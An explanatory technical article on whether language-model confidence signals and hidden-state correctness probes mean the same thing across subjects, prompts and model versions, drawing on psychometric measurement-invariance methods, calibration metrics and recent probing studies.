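# Testing whether a language model's confidence signals mean the same thing across subjects, languages, prompts and model versions

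## What a confidence signal is, and what it means for it to keep its meaning

A confidence signal is a number from a language model that people use as an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Developers use it to decide whether a system should show an answer to a user or send it to a human for review. They usually check the signal on one set of questions with known answers, such as English trivia, and then rely on it for other subjects and languages, reworded prompts, and later versions of the model. This is safe only if a given score still means the same thing in those cases. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, call this property measurement invariance and have had methods for testing it since the early 1970s.

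Research on confidence in language models is more recent. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models could estimate with some success whether their own answers were true. After further training, the models could also predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines how models produce a stated confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds that models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones is generally weak to moderate.

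### The signals

Kadavath and colleagues used the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" in one of their prompts. Suppose a model correctly answers "Thomas Jefferson".

Verbalised confidence is the easiest signal to obtain. The tester asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes "90 per cent" or picks a phrase such as "fairly confident". This requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works for models available only through an online interface.

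A language model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token before one is picked. One confidence signal is the average log-probability of the picked tokens. If "Thomas" had probability 0.60 and "Jefferson" 0.98, the average would be −0.27, equivalent to about 0.77 per token. Token probability also depends on how many ways the answer can be worded. A model that might equally well begin with "Thomas", "Jefferson" or "It was" gives each opening a low probability, although all three lead to the same answer. A fixed list of options mostly removes this problem, because one can take the probability of the chosen option among the candidates, as *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) does for classification tasks.

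To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues put the question and a proposed answer into a new prompt and ask the model whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding examples helped, and on short-answer tasks so did listing the model's other attempts at the same question. In their example, which asks for the third US president, the listed attempts are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington.

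A list like that is itself a confidence signal. Two of the five attempts name Jefferson, so the agreement on his name is 0.4. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refine this idea by grouping answers that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of probability in each group. Using simple counts, the five presidential attempts fall into groups of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.33 with natural logarithms. Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five with different meanings would give 1.61. High entropy means low confidence. The method misses errors that a model makes every time, such as a misconception learned from its training data, because these produce perfect agreement. It also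 takes more computation, because the model has to answer each question several times.

### How a probe is made

A confidence probe is a small classifier that works from the model's internal activations. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on a set of questions with known answers, saves the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position, often the last token of the prompt, and labels each answer right (1) or wrong (0). Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b in

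score = w·h + b

that best predict the labels. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this score into a number between 0 and 1, as in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). With a toy hidden state of two numbers, h = (0.9, 0.9), weights (2, −1) and b = 0.5, the raw score is 1.4 and the probe's confidence 0.80. Real hidden states run to thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

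*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes a typical way to train a probe. The training set had 2,000 arithmetic problems, of which the model got 1,600 right, and the regression gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers. The researchers chose layer 25 by cross-validation, repeatedly training the probe on four fifths of the problems and scoring it on the remaining fifth. Some probes are more elaborate, such as the one in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which is a transformer, the same kind of network as the language model.

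The last step is to choose a threshold. The developer takes labelled cases that were not used in training (each case is a question and the model's answer), calculates what share of the answers above each possible threshold is correct, and picks a threshold that meets the requirement. The system then releases answers above the threshold and holds back the rest. Probes are attractive for continuous monitoring because they don't need repeated sampling, and *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that running its probes takes less computation than generating a single token.

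These signals often disagree, which suggests that they do not all measure the same quantity. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar in which the direction in activation space that predicts accuracy was nearly at right angles to the direction behind verbalised confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares signals across five Qwen2.5 models and reports a rank correlation of only 0.086 between raw verbalised confidence and a probe's output. However, the probe predicted whether the model's sampled answers would vary in meaning, not whether they were correct.

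### Discrimination and calibration

A confidence signal can be good in two ways. One is discrimination, which is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state.

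Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers are right, so about 80 per cent of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch as a single number. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, commonly ten, and ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by bin size. The result depends somewhat on how the answers are binned. On one set of questions, Ghosh and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with ten.

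The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a signal that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. For any single question, the expected score is lowest when the confidence equals the true chance of being right, so confidence that is too high or too low makes it worse.

Two invented signals, applied to the same 100 answers of which 60 are right, show how the measures come apart.

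| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.58 for 50 answers (29 right), 0.62 for the other 50 (31 right) | 0.90 for 50 answers (40 right), 0.30 for the other 50 (20 right) |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.210 |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated but almost useless for picking out correct answers. A system that kept only the higher-scoring half of its answers would be right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if it kept them all. Signal B is overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom, but its upper half is right 80 per cent of the time. B has the better Brier score because the score reflects both calibration and how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The score equals a calibration term, minus a resolution term (how far accuracy in each bin departs from overall accuracy), plus a constant set by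 the overall accuracy. For B that is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21.

Verbalised confidence behaved like signal A on the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all their signals. Its ECE was 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among samples, so it looked better calibrated. But its resolution was half as large (0.032 against 0.064) and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). The models were right on only 28 per cent of these questions, and verbalised confidence, once recalibrated, stayed close to that base rate almost everywhere. Low calibration error without a measure of discrimination is therefore weak evidence that a signal is useful for monitoring.

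### When a score keeps its meaning

All of these figures describe a signal on one collection of questions. Measurement invariance concerns comparisons between collections, and it starts from a latent variable, which is a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and infer from several measurements that depend on it. Anxiety is a standard example in psychology, with questionnaire answers as the measurements. For a language model, the latent variable might be how reliably the model can answer a given question. If that is high, stated confidence, agreement among samples and the probe's score should all tend to be high.

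Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the formal definition, which the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the observed score, ξ the latent variable, g the group and F the distribution of scores. In words, once the latent value is fixed, knowing the group does not help predict the score. If the model can answer a history question and a law question equally dependably, their scores may differ by chance, but neither subject should tend to get higher scores. Sühr and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme with a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot has died.

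People's answers to the same questionnaire can change meaning over time. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, describe a study of soldiers who filled in a post-traumatic stress questionnaire before and after traumatic events in Afghanistan or Iraq. The relation between the soldiers' underlying stress and their answers had shifted, which made it virtually impossible to compare the two sets of scores. Something similar could happen between language models. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, warn that a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another.

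Strict invariance rarely holds in practice, and psychometricians work with several weaker and stronger versions of it. *To Check or Not to Check?* argues that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement, partly because tests of invariance can't detect an influence that shifts every item equally. This matters for confidence signals because an unfamiliar subject could plausibly inflate all of them at once.

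Suppose, then, that a developer trains a probe on history questions and finds that of the answers scoring about 0.8, 80 per cent are right. The system releases anything at 0.8 or above. It later starts to receive law questions, where formal wording happens to push the probe's score up, and only 55 per cent of the answers scoring 0.8 are right. Among a thousand such answers there are now 450 errors where the developer expects 200. Nothing in the system's logs need look unusual, because the scores cover the same range as before and a normal share of answers passes. Only grading the law answers would reveal the problem, and the probe was there to save that labour. Comparisons go wrong as well: a higher average score in law could lead the developer to think the model is better at law than at history. (Equal measurement does not by itself guarantee equal accuracy at a given score, and the two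 demands can conflict when the model is right more often in one subject than in another.)

The law and history figures are made up, but shifts of this size do occur. Yang and colleagues used a version of P(True) that asks a model whether it can answer a question, and compared the result with the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. Qwen3-8B's Brier score was 0.048 on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, and 0.601 on SimpleQA, which contains hard factual questions. Random confidence scores would have scored 0.311 on SimpleQA. A Brier score of 0.601 corresponds to a typical gap of almost 0.8 between the model's confidence and its success rate, so high confidence was a fair guide on the arithmetic problems but badly misleading on the factual questions.

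Checking discrimination alone would miss some of these shifts, as an early result from Kadavath and colleagues illustrates. Using only trivia, they retrained a whole model, rather than a probe on a frozen one, to predict from a question whether it would answer correctly. On trivia, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. On a story-completion task, it largely broke down, with an AUROC of 0.606 and uniformly low confidence scores. On arithmetic, the AUROC rose to 0.928, but the Brier score worsened to 0.194, compared with 0.042 for a predictor whose training had included arithmetic. The trivia-trained predictor still ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its confidence scores no longer matched the model's success rate, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have let through a different share of errors on arithmetic.

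## Deciding what the signal should track and ruling out substitutes

Tests of measurement invariance compare scores at a fixed value of the latent variable, so a tester first has to decide what that variable is. Suppose that verbalised confidence, agreement among samples and a probe all track whether the model judges its own answer to be right. They could pass every invariance test between history and law, because self-judgement affects them the same way in both subjects. Passing would show only that the signals measure self-judgement consistently, and the model could still be wrong far more often in law at the same score.

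A probe that predicts one target well can also fail on a closely related one. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five model variants chains of arithmetic in which an earlier step sometimes contained a planted error. A linear probe detected the planted errors with AUROCs above 0.98. But among the chains that contained an error, the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the model would recover or end with a wrong answer. A developer told only that the probe "detects errors" could mistakenly expect it to identify wrong final answers.

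### Four targets that usually agree

A probe trained on right and wrong answers might be tracking any of these properties:

- The answer is correct.
- The model judges the answer to be correct when asked.
- The model would give the same answer again.
- The question is easy for language models in general.

On most questions, correctness, the model's endorsement of its answer, its consistency and the ease of the question for other models all agree. A model asked for the capital of France answers Paris, endorses that answer and would repeat it, as would almost any other model. But a small model asked for the capital of Australia might answer Sydney every time and endorse it, even though the question is easy for most models. Only correctness is low in that case, so a probe that tracked any of the other properties would give "Sydney" a high score.

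A probe trained on correctness labels can still track the model's judgement of its own answers, or the difficulty of the question, instead of correctness. Logistic regression uses whatever pattern in the hidden state separates the two labels, and if self-judgement matches correctness in nine cases out of ten, a pattern that follows self-judgement separates them well. Success on a new subject doesn't show that the probe tracks correctness either. A probe that tracks self-judgement will transfer from arithmetic to film trivia if the model judges its own answers reasonably well in both, and one that tracks difficulty will transfer if hard questions look similar in both.

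The property a probe tracks affects what it can detect. A self-judgement probe misses wrong answers that the model judges to be correct, which are the errors a monitor is most needed to catch. A repeatability probe can replace sampling several answers and uses less compute, but both methods miss errors that the model makes every time. A difficulty probe gives roughly the same score whichever model is answering, so it would not show whether a new version had become better or worse.

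### Testing on cases where correctness and self-judgement conflict

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates correctness from self-judgement by collecting answers on which the two differ. Lu sampled eight answers to each question from a model and kept the question only if at least one answer was right and at least one was wrong. Lu then picked one of each at random and asked the same model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The probabilities of "yes" and "no" gave a self-judgement score between 0 and 1. Lu kept only pairs in which both scores were clear (at most 0.3 or at least 0.7). The hidden states came from the last token of each answer, before Lu asked the model whether the answer was correct.

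Every remaining answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Let μA be the average hidden state in cell A, and likewise for the other cells. Lu computes two directions in activation space:

self-judgement direction = [(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)] / 2

correctness direction = [(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)] / 2

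Answers in A and B are all right, and answers in C and D are all wrong. Within each pair, the two groups differ only in whether the model endorses the answers, so averaging the two differences gives the change in the hidden state that goes with self-judgement. The second formula does the same for correctness. The two directions add up to μA − μD, the difference between right answers the model endorses and wrong answers it rejects. A researcher who fits a probe only to cases where correctness and self-judgement agree gets this mixture.

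Lu scores an answer by taking the dot product of its hidden state with a direction. Correctness and the model's own judgement conflict in cell B, where the model judges a correct answer wrong, and in cell C, where it judges a wrong answer correct. A signal that tracks correctness should rank B above C, while one that tracks self-judgement should do the reverse.

A toy example shows how ordinary validation can miss the difference. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is +2 for answers the model endorses and −2 for those it rejects. The correctness direction is then (2, 0), the self-judgement direction is (0, 4) and the mixture is (2, 4). The mixture scores right, endorsed answers (A) at 10, wrong, endorsed answers (C) at 6, right, rejected answers (B) at −6 and wrong, rejected answers (D) at −10. If 100 answers include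 45 each of A and D and five each of B and C, the mixture's AUROC for correctness is 0.99, even though it ranks every wrong answer the model endorsed above every right answer it rejected.

Lu ran the test on four models, using 5,549 mathematics questions and 17,856 records about which actor played a given film role. Lu took the directions from one domain and applied them unchanged to conflict cases in the other. The table below shows AUROCs averaged over the middle-to-late layers. The self-judgement column measures how well the directions rank endorsed answers above rejected ones, and the correctness column measures how well they rank right answers above wrong ones.

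| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
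| OLMo-3-7B | films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction kept its meaning in all eight transfers. The correctness direction fell below chance in all eight, so it tended to score wrong answers that the model had endorsed above right answers that it had rejected. Transfer alone doesn't explain this, because the correctness direction was still below chance in seven of eight cases when Lu fitted and tested the directions within one domain, on separate questions. In Lu's model of the hidden state, this can happen if the two directions overlap, because part of the self-judgement effect then enters the correctness score and, if large enough, determines the ranking.

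Because these directions are unusual constructions, Lu also tried a standard one, the average hidden state of right answers minus that of wrong answers, which uses no self-judgement labels. Each question contributed one right and one wrong answer, so this direction could not simply pick out easy questions. It also ranked C above B in all eight transfers, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for that reversed order. The gap between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted for each answer's length and the probability the model had assigned to it.

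The pattern also held on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Lu used neither benchmark for fitting. Across 16 combinations of model, source and benchmark, the self-judgement direction had AUROCs of 0.544 to 0.823 and the correctness direction 0.206 to 0.487. The models judged answer letters that Lu supplied, and some groups of answers were small. In one control analysis, for example, Llama-3.1-8B had only 13 right-but-rejected answers on MMLU, and OLMo-3-7B had only 4.

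The study's main limit is its selection of cases. Lu kept only questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly, and for which it judged both answers with high confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, that left 912 pairs from the 17,856 film records. Conflict cases made up 41 per cent of that model's retained mathematics answers, but they may be much rarer in ordinary use. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. The directions were simple differences of averages, so a nonlinear probe or one trained for a particular task might do better. A "yes" from the model may reflect familiarity, fluency or a habit of agreeing as well as an assessment of the answer.

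Even so, given these results, anyone who presents a transferable probe as a correctness probe needs to show that it tracks correctness. Collecting conflict cases takes little work compared with labelling a new subject, since it requires only answer labels and one extra question to the model per answer.

### Baselines that use only the question

Ruling out question difficulty requires a different check, which compares the probe with a classifier that uses only the wording of the question. If the classifier predicts correctness as well as the probe does, the probe's success is no evidence that the hidden state holds any information beyond what the wording provides.

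Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B's code would pass its tests, and evaluated it on 444 programming tasks. The probe used the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and had an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, since success rates tend to vary with the length of the task description, and more flexible classifiers did no better using length alone. Di Cicco then removed the linear effect of prompt length by fitting a straight line that predicted each of the hidden state's 2,560 values from prompt length and keeping only the residuals. A probe trained on the residuals still had an AUROC of 0.842.

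Prompt length therefore explains little of this probe's performance, but it is also a weak proxy for difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the model solved 40 per cent of them at the first attempt, so a probe that detected hard problems could do well without picking up anything specific to this model. A stronger baseline would include the task's wording and difficulty rating.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used baselines of this kind, starting with the words of the question and then adding numerical features, the subject area, and a category for expected difficulty. Some benchmarks combine well-known older facts with events after the model's training data ends. The model gets most of the older questions right and most of the newer ones wrong, so a probe that only detects dates can appear to predict correctness. To avoid this,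 Kazei's benchmark of 784 questions includes obscure older facts, of which Qwen3-1.7B got only a third right.

On that benchmark, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was at most about three percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, which is within the variation between test folds. Among the obscure facts, it was 2.5 points less accurate. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points on two sets of general-knowledge questions, balanced so that half the answers were right. Those margins were 2.2 and 5.7 times as large as Qwen's on the same sets. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, graded all the answers, including Llama's, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. But a difference this large suggests that developers need to repeat the check for each model.

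Another way to rule out difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question, as Lu did when sampling pairs. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies this to models that pass their input through the same layers several times. Across different questions, the hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.683, and a baseline of token log-probabilities and six question features had 0.681. Adding the hidden states to that baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05, which the paper treats as unresolved. On pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the hidden states reached 0.740, while the baseline picked the right answer only 52 per cent of the time. This suggests that the hidden states track more than difficulty, but the test had only 73 pairs and the confidence interval runs from 0.636 to 0.831.

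### Probes on another model's activations

A list of surface features can never cover everything that makes a question hard, so Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used other language models as the baseline in *Masked by Consensus*. They gave the same questions to two models and trained a probe on each model's hidden states to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Information that comes from the question alone should be available from either model. If the first model's hidden states contain additional information about whether it will answer correctly, the probe trained on them should do better.

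The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, a probe on another model did about as well as the model's own probe for all three models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. So a good AUROC on an ordinary test set is weak evidence that a probe detects something specific to its model.

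However, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematics problems. If another model's hidden states contain a signal about that model's own success, the signal will therefore usually predict the first model's success too. Ashuach and colleagues removed this advantage by testing only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They still trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on the disagreements could have learned to invert the other model's result.

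On these questions, the model's own probe was better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it had no such advantage in mathematics. The researchers suggest that factual accuracy depends on what a particular model has memorised, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can represent. Consistent with this, the factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth.

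The advantage is small. The paper's headline gain of about 5 per cent is a share of the distance between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. In an extended analysis that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a competitor, the gains for the original three models were between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. For Gemma on the TriviaQA dataset, the gain of 0.034 was 6.8 per cent of the remaining distance, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best competing probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. Some gains were larger at the best layer, but on the questions where models differ, even a model's own probe separated right from wrong answers poorly.

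Verbalised confidence may also depend on shared difficulty. *LLM Metacognition*, a study by Moran, Whiting and Yao from the company Pareto, asked 19 leading models whether they could answer questions from the reading test SQuAD, with the passages removed. The models replied yes or no before answering. The analysis assumed that each reply depends on whether a value on an underlying continuous scale passes a cut-off. It used tetrachoric correlation, a psychometric method for yes/no data, to estimate how closely the models' scales were related.

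One shared factor explained 55 per cent of the variation. A second explained 30 per cent, but a similar factor appeared when the researchers shuffled the questions, so they attribute it to models that say yes or no almost every time. On this account, the models rank questions by difficulty in much the same way and differ mainly in how cautious they are. Models with higher average confidence were not significantly more accurate (slope 0.097, p = 0.5). The researchers also reproduced each model's replies with about 80 per cent agreement by shifting the activations of a separate model, Mistral-7B, along a single direction.

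Moran and colleagues conclude that the shared signal is probably not self-knowledge, but the factor analysis alone can't establish that. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so even 19 models with perfect knowledge of their own abilities would produce a strong common factor. A more direct test would check whether each model's replies predict its own successes better than they predict the other models' successes, as in the comparison of probes above. The lack of a link between average confidence and average accuracy is a bigger problem for anyone comparing models, because a more confident model can't be assumed to be more accurate.

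### Whether hidden states add to the output

A probe that tracks correctness may still be unnecessary if the model's output already contains the same information. Results on this question depend heavily on how much of the output researchers use as a baseline.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a large advantage for hidden states over log-probability. They used fifty labelled questions to compute the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers, and scored new answers along that direction. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice science questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for the answer's log-probability. On TruthfulQA, choosing the answer with the highest score raised accuracy from 29–40 per cent to 72–81 per cent across five models. But log-probability was the only output signal they compared, and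 it does badly on TruthfulQA, which is designed to attract plausible falsehoods. The advantage disappeared in free-text generation. The researchers used a direction fitted on the science questions to choose among five sampled answers to each trivia question, and accuracy was 35.3 per cent, compared with 36.0 per cent for the model's default answer. They attribute this to a mismatch in format, because they had fitted the direction on short, uniform answers and the sampled ones varied in length and wording.

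In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a much stronger baseline for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It combined the chosen answer, its format, its text, the prompt, and signals including token probabilities and agreement among samples. They then measured how much adding a hidden-state probe raised the AUROC.

| Task and model | Output and prompt | Hidden states alone | Both together | Gain |
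|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The hidden states alone did better on open recall than on multiple choice, but they added far less on open recall. The choice of target helps explain this. In the recall task, the model had to give the catalogue number of a cybersecurity weakness or attack technique from its description. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a number that does not exist, so a real number for the wrong entry passed. For Qwen, the catalogue number in the answer alone predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.983, which left the hidden states little to add.

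The multiple-choice gains are larger, but they also depend on the baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues added the full text of its response to the baseline, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. The gain grew when they removed the token probabilities and sampling signals, although the combined detector became worse. A large improvement over a weak baseline may therefore show only that the developer left out useful output signals.

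## Running the configural, metric and scalar tests

After deciding what the signals should track, the tester then checks whether they track it in the same way in every group. Psychologists and survey researchers usually do this with multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis, which the statistician Karl Jöreskog introduced in 1971. They estimate how strongly the answer to each question depends on the latent variable, and test whether the same estimates fit every group.

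### Cases in place of people

*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) explains the method using attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States. Each respondent rates three statements, such as "immigrants should be welcome". In the data table, each row is a person, each column holds the ratings for one statement, and the countries are the groups.

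For confidence signals, each row of the data is a case and each column is a signal. A tester comparing history with law might take 1,000 questions from each subject and record four signals for every answer: verbalised confidence, average token log-probability, agreement among samples, and a probe's score. The groups in this example are subjects, but they could be languages, prompt wordings or model versions. The latent variable, written θ, is how reliably the model can answer the question. The method uses only the signals, so the tester doesn't have to grade any answers, but the result is not direct evidence about correctness.

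Four signals are the practical minimum for testing a factor model with one latent variable. With three signals, the model has six numbers to estimate from three variances and three covariances, so it can normally reproduce them exactly and its fit can't be tested. Four signals provide ten variances and covariances for estimating eight numbers, which makes a test possible. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, had this problem with surveys that asked only three questions about social trust and three about political trust, and combined the two sets in one model to make it testable.

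The signals should be separate measurements. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* is encouraging here, because it found that a model's internal representations explained much of the variation in verbalised confidence that token log-probabilities did not. But each signal must also depend strongly enough on θ. Standardised loadings express this dependence on a common scale, and in a one-factor model the correlation between two signals is the product of their loadings. Leitgöb and colleagues suggest a minimum loading of 0.3 to 0.4. The very low correlation that Ghosh and colleagues found between verbalised confidence and a probe would put at least one of the two below 0.3. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites similar evidence from earlier work, in which probes had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where verbalised confidence was close to chance. For such a model,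 the tester would have to replace verbalised confidence with another signal, such as P(True).

Researchers can also treat whole language models as the people and benchmark questions as the items. This is the usual design in item response theory, a family of methods that estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies it to multilingual benchmarks. The design suits questions about the benchmark itself, such as whether a translated question is harder than the original for models of equal ability. It also requires many models. Sühr and colleagues count more than 4,500 on one public leaderboard, although models fine-tuned from the same original are far from independent.

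Treating cases as people suits a developer who has one language model and one probe, and who wants to know whether that model's signals mean the same thing in history as in law. The design that treats many models as people is of little use to this developer. It also suits probes poorly, because each language model has its own hidden states and needs its own probe, so every "person" would take a different test.

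### The factor model and its levels

For each signal in each group, the factor model is

s = τ + λθ + ε

Here s is the score, and the intercept τ is the expected score when θ is 0. The loading λ is how much the score rises when θ rises by 1. The residual ε, which averages zero, covers everything else that affects the score for that case. Since θ has no natural unit, testers often set its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in one group.

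Suppose a system releases an answer when the probe's raw score is at least 1. If we ignore noise, the score reaches 1 when θ = (1 − τ)/λ. In this invented example, the model is equally good at three subjects, and θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each.

| Subject | τ | λ | θ needed for release | Share of answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
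| Law | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2% |
| Medicine | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 34% |

The system holds back answers in law that it would have released in history, and it releases answers in medicine with θ between 0.4 and 1 that it would have held back in history. A developer who looked only at the release rates would conclude that the model is best at medicine and worst at law. Checking AUROC subject by subject would not correct this mistake, because a higher θ still gives a higher score within each subject. With noise, the smaller loading in law would also lower the AUROC there. The intercept shift adds 0.6 to every medical score, whereas the error in the law scores is zero at θ = 0 and grows as θ moves away from 0.

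Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, and each adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal in all groups | What testers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which signals depend on which latent variable | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | How θ varies with something else, such as question length |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ | Also the average of θ |
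| Strict | Also the variance of the residuals ε | No further group comparisons |

In the example, the history and medicine pair passes the metric test but fails the scalar test, while the history and law pair fails the metric test. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, most applied studies don't test strict invariance, because it has no direct consequences for comparing averages and relationships.

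But a monitor acts on single answers, where the noise does matter. If ε varies more in law than in history, a high score in law is more often due to chance, so it is evidence of a lower θ than the same score in history. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that even under scalar invariance, two people with the same total score have the same expected latent value only if their groups also have equal averages and the test is equally reliable in both. The effect can be small. In Sočan's example of a resilience questionnaire, more educated people averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher than less educated people, and the reliability coefficients were 0.79 and 0.84 respectively. At the less educated group's average score, Sočan's formula gives a difference in expected resilience between the groups of only about 0.07 standard deviations.

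### Fitting and constraining

Software estimates the parameters by finding the values that come closest to reproducing the observed means, variances and covariances of the signals. If θ has mean α and variance ψ in a group, the factor model implies that a signal's mean is τ + λα and that the covariance between two signals is λ₁λ₂ψ. *Testing for Measurement Invariance*, a guide to the Mplus program, sets out which parameters to hold equal across groups at each step. The steps in one common version are as follows.

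1. For the configural model, the tester lets every group have its own loadings, intercepts and residual variances, and fixes the mean of θ at 0 and its variance at 1 in every group.
2. For the metric model, the tester makes the loadings equal across groups. The variance of θ stays at 1 in the first group, but the software now estimates it in the others.
3. For the scalar model, the tester makes the intercepts equal as well, and the software estimates the mean of θ in every group but the first.
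4. For the strict model, the tester also makes the residual variances equal.

With four signals and two groups, the model has to reproduce 28 means, variances and covariances. As the number of free parameters falls from 24 to 21, 18 and then 14, the fit can only stay the same or get worse, and the tester has to judge whether any loss of fit is large enough to matter.

The mean of θ becomes free only at the scalar step because it can't be separated from the intercepts before then. Suppose the average probe score is 0.6 higher in law than in history, and the loading is 1 in both. The intercept may be 0.6 higher in law, or the model may be better at law by 0.6 on the θ scale. The probe alone isn't enough to tell which, because it provides only one mean and one variance per group, from which the tester would have to estimate an intercept, a loading, a residual variance, and the mean and variance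 of θ. Adding three more signals can help. If all four have loadings of 1 and average 0.6 higher in law, a higher mean of θ accounts for all the differences and the scalar model fits. If only the probe's average is higher, no single value for the mean of θ can reproduce all four averages, and the poor fit can be traced to the probe.

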